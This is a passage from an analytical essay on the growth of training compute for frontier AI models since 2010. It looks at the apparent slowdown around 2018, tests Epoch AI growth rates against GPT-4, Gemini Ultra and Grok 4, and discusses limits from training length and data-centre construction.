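The three rates multiply to only 3.6x because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year, close to the direct measurement. Utilisation seems to have risen too, by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models. A later estimate of growth in training time, for frontier language models since 2020, is slightly lower, at 1.4x a year.

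These rates cover only the years after the break. If the number of chips had been growing at the same rate before 2018, it could account for 40% of growth since then and none of the slowdown. Identifying the cause would require the same three rates for the earlier period.

Epoch AI also tried starting the analysis in 2017 and 2019. The results were very similar, except that chip speed grew 1.6x a year from 2017, compared with 1.4x from 2018. This suggests an unusually large improvement in chips around the break, when the V100 appeared. But some of the difference may come from Epoch AI's assumptions. Where a paper doesn't give the number format, Epoch AI uses 32-bit speeds for certain chips before June 2017 and 16-bit speeds from then on. One extra year is also too little to establish a trend before the break.

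One comparison does fit the overhang explanation. The computing power behind a frontier run (the number of chips times their speed) grew about 2.4x a year, and Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019. If developers had used up the spare compute by 2018, they could afterwards have grown their runs faster than their clusters only by training for longer. But companies build these clusters largely to train such models, so the two rates might match even if cluster size had not limited the runs.

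### The same factors before 2018

Cottier and colleagues collected hardware data to estimate training costs. The data include the number of chips, training time and utilisation, which makes them useful for testing whether growth changed in 2018, but they begin in October 2015 and so cover little more than two years before then.

OpenAI's 2018 appendix goes back further and gives hardware details for nine training runs. For some of these runs, the details are only a check on a count of operations.

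| System | First published | Chips | Days | Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2012 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | 2013 | 1 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | 8 | 10 | 3.5 |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 | 15 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech2 | 2015 | 16 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Google's neural translation | 2016 | 96 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Xception | 2016 | 60 | 30 | 8.5 |
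| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 | 28 | 4.2 |

(For Google's translation system, the table describes the research version. OpenAI multiplied its compute by about 32 to allow for the larger production version.)

Fitting an exponential trend to each column gives growth of about 3.3x a year in the number of chips, 1.3x in training time and 1.4x in chip speed. Multiplied together, these give a little over 6x a year, close to the rate estimated for frontier models before the break. The number of chips grew much faster before 2018 than afterwards, at 3.3x a year compared with 1.7x. Chip speed grew at about the same rate in both periods, and training time grew more slowly before 2018.

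With nine runs, the 90% interval for growth in the number of chips is wide, from 2.2x to 5.0x a year, but still above the rate since 2018. Leaving out Neural Architecture Search, which used far more chips than the rest, lowers the estimate to 2.7x a year.

Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, tracks the size of the largest training clusters from before the break to after it. The record grew only about 1.5x a year, from the 800 GPUs used for Neural Architecture Search to the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Neural Architecture Search used exceptionally many GPUs for its time, but growth is still only 1.9x a year when measured from the 96 chips used for Google's translation system.

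The evidence therefore suggests that the number of chips per run grew more slowly, as one might expect from OpenAI's account of how quickly researchers had learned to use more chips at once. This evidence is weak because OpenAI picked the nine runs as worked examples and none dates from 2017. Some also produced models that weren't among the ten largest of their time, so the comparison with Epoch AI's frontier sample is rough.

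Even firm evidence of a slowdown wouldn't identify its cause, because a shortage of large clusters, engineering difficulty and slower growth in spending would all limit the number of chips used in a training run. Some of the measured slowdown may instead come from how the top-ten list selects models.

Company records could separate the three explanations, all of which remain plausible without them. If developers had used up an overhang, the share of a company's suitable chips used in its largest run should have risen until about 2018 and then levelled off. If engineering was the obstacle, companies should have had suitable chips that they couldn't use efficiently in a single run. If money was the limit, spending on the largest runs should have slowed even though chips and the means to connect them were available.

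## How much does the break matter for forecasts?

A difference in the assumed growth rate compounds with every year of a forecast. Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis gives four candidate rates for frontier models, based on different treatments of the break, the AlphaGo systems and the time window.

| Growth a year | Fit to frontier models | Growth over five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
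| 3.3x | Since a kink in January 2018, with the AlphaGo systems | 390x | 5.8 years |
| 4.2x | Since a kink in January 2018, without them | 1,300x | 4.8 years |
| 5.3x | Straight line, 2010 to May 2024 | 4,200x | 4.1 years |
| 6.9x | Straight line, 2010 to June 2020 | 15,600x | 3.6 years |

After five years, the fastest growth rate gives 40 times as much compute as the slowest, but all four rates reach a thousandfold increase within a little over two years of each other. The choice of rate therefore matters much more for predicting the size of the largest run in a given year than for predicting roughly when a run will reach a given size.

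Even if we were certain that growth slowed in 2018, forecasts would still span a wide range. The interval around 4.2x runs from 3.6x to 4.9x a year, which is wider than the gap between 4.2x and 5.3x. Over five years, it compounds to between 600x and 2,800x. Epoch AI recommends a baseline of 4x to 5x a year, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups, which compounds to between 1,000x and 3,100x over the same period.

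### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI tested whether this baseline would have predicted the largest models of 2023. The test started from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP and appeared in late May 2020.

| Model | Released | Predicted at 4x a year (FLOP) | Predicted at 5x a year (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

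Both estimates fall between the two predictions, but this is a weak test. Epoch AI had fitted its rates to data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the predictions were unlikely to be far off.

The result also depends on starting from GPT-3. Epoch AI estimated at the time that AlphaGo Zero had used slightly more compute than GPT-3, and projecting 4x annual growth from that estimate would overestimate Gemini Ultra's compute about 30-fold. The same calculation gives about a sixteenth of Gemini Ultra's compute if it starts from the much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero in the newer list.

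Epoch AI's estimate of Gemini Ultra's training compute also changed. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), published in March 2024, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Two months later, Epoch AI's article used 5 × 10²⁵. The older figure matches growth of 5x a year exactly, while the newer one is closer to 4x.

A fairer test uses only models released before June 2020. Until then, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Epoch AI considers the projections from these rates reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That assessment is generous, because the projections for Gemini Ultra range from about 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The frontier rate, the natural choice for predicting the largest models, overestimates the compute used for GPT-4 threefold and for Gemini Ultra fivefold.

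### Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, still the largest known run, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model makes a better test than the two earlier ones because Epoch AI's data ended more than a year before its release in July 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 is 5.1 years, so growth of 4.2x a year predicts

3 × 10²³ × 4.2^5.1 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The same calculation gives 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 3.3x a year, 1.5 × 10²⁷ at 5.3x and 5.7 × 10²⁷ at 6.9x. The forecast using the rate from before June 2020 (6.9x) is more than eleven times the estimate, and the forecast using a straight line through the whole period (5.3x) is three times the estimate. The estimate implies that compute grew 4.3x a year between the two models.

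The 4.2x rate does very well here, but that depends on the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes that training took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on xAI's often vague statements about how much it scaled up. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so that many hours would give 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. To reach the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips would have needed 56% utilisation, somewhat above the usual 30–50%, unless xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run. At the usual utilisation, growth since GPT-3 would be 3.8x to 4.2x a year. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, growth could be anywhere from 3.5x to 5.3x a year.

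The growth rate also depends on the end date. If Grok 4 still held the record in September 2026, growth from GPT-3 to that month was only 3.2x a year, but developers publish too little to confirm that no larger model existed. If the record did stay flat, a lack of hardware wouldn't explain it. According to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the data center could do that many runs each month. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in five or six weeks.

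Whether a company sets a record also depends on how it chooses to use its chips. Transformer reports that the big AI companies were devoting a lot of compute to experiments that compare training methods. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* predicted that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 or 2025 if compute kept growing 4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The forecast was right, but it did not require an accurate growth rate. Starting from GPT-3, any rate between 2.8x and 5.0x a year leads to a crossing in those two years.

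### How one projection chose its rate

Scharre wrote his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, to help policymakers write rules that would not quickly go out of date. He chose between two growth rates that Epoch AI published in 2023. Training compute had doubled every 6.3 months across state-of-the-art models since 2010, and every 7.0 months among the largest models since 2015. He used the 7.0-month doubling time, which is growth of 3.3x a year, because he was interested in the cost of the largest models.

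He started from GPT-4, which he dated to 2022, when its training finished. He put its final training run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million. At his growth rate, compute would reach 1,000 times GPT-4's in 2028, at a cost of around $10 billion. The table applies other growth rates to the same starting point.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Compute in 2030, relative to GPT-4 | Years from 2022 to 1,000 times GPT-4 |
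|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 10 months | 780x | 8.3 |
| Largest models since 2015 (Scharre's choice) | 7.0 months | 13,000x | 5.8 |
| State-of-the-art models since 2010 | 6.3 months | 39,000x | 5.2 |
| Frontier since 2018, without AlphaGo | 5.8 months | 97,000x | 4.8 |
| Frontier, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months | 620,000x | 4.1 |
| Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | 320 million x | 2.8 |

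Scharre points out that an error in the starting cost stays the same size, while an error in the growth rate compounds. His 95% interval for the doubling time, 5.7 to 8.6 months, implies between 2,300 and 120,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2030.

His cost projection also depends on how fast compute grows. With compute doubling every 7.0 months and chip performance per dollar every 25.2 months, he calculated that costs would double every 9.7 months (1/7.0 − 1/25.2 = 1/9.7). At that rate, a training run would cost $20 billion about seven years after GPT-4. If compute grew 5.3x a year, a run would reach that cost in four and a half years.

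Scharre didn't expect costs to keep rising at that pace, since he thought a large company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year. In a second projection, the doubling time for costs lengthens by 1.5 months each year, which delays the 1,000-fold milestone by two years, to 2030. Replacing his growth rate with 5.3x would have brought the milestone forward by 1.7 years, so the choice of historical rate matters about as much as whether spending growth slows.

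So far, forecasts based on his slow rate have been fairly close. For 2025, that rate implies about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of $660 million, in 2022 dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million. From the same starting point, growth of 4.2x a year would give 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 5.3x would give 3.1 × 10²⁷.

This doesn't show that 3.3x is the true growth rate. GPT-4 was a very high starting point. According to Scharre, it used ten times the compute of the median trend for large models at the time. He also counted from the end of its training instead of its release, which adds months of projected growth. With GPT-3 as the starting point, 4.2x best matched the same Grok 4 estimate.

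### A limit on training time

A forecaster also has to decide how long a growth rate will last. Extrapolating the pre-2018 rate would have given badly wrong forecasts within a few years, and nobody has established why frontier growth slowed around then. Growth could slow again, partly because some of it comes from longer training runs, and their length has a foreseeable limit.

A developer who starts a long run commits to today's algorithms and chips. Waiting a few months would give access to better ones, so beyond a certain length a shorter run that starts later produces a better model on the same date. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, or about 4.05x together. If a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts T years, its value is proportional to

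T × 4.05^(−T)

This is highest when T is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. The interval around that estimate is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models would reach that limit around May 2027 if it kept growing at its recent rate of 1.4x a year. The interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. That slowdown, 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, is a little smaller than the 0.18 estimated for 2018.

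If this happened two years into a five-year forecast, compute would grow about 1,100x instead of 3,100x over the five years. Missing that break would cause nearly as large an error as using 5.3x instead of 4.2x for today's annual growth rate. But developers might compensate by building clusters faster or spreading a training run across several clusters.

### Longer construction times

Growth in the number of chips may slow as well. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will more likely expand about tenfold at a time and see how the resulting products sell before paying for the next expansion. Each expansion takes longer than the last, because it requires a larger kind of project.

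| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

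Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that kept growing about 2.2x a year, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or about 2035 allowing for the longer lead times.

The size of the delay is very uncertain. The same article later puts the increase in lead time at eight months per tenfold step instead of a year, and says it might be only four. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though such projects typically take one to two years. Companies can also take over existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

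The argument also applies to a company's total compute more than to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies gave training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI is more optimistic on its trends page, where it writes that growth in training compute and cost appears set to continue through 2030.

Long construction times make the near future easier to forecast, because companies have to announce or start building their largest sites well in advance. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough compute for over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training run grew from Grok 4's level at 4.2x a year until then, that run would occupy the whole site for four months. At 5.3x it would take seven months,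 and at 6.9x about fourteen, well beyond Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run. Developers could shorten these times by using 8-bit arithmetic or linking several sites, but 6.9x a year looks implausible even without evidence from before 2020.
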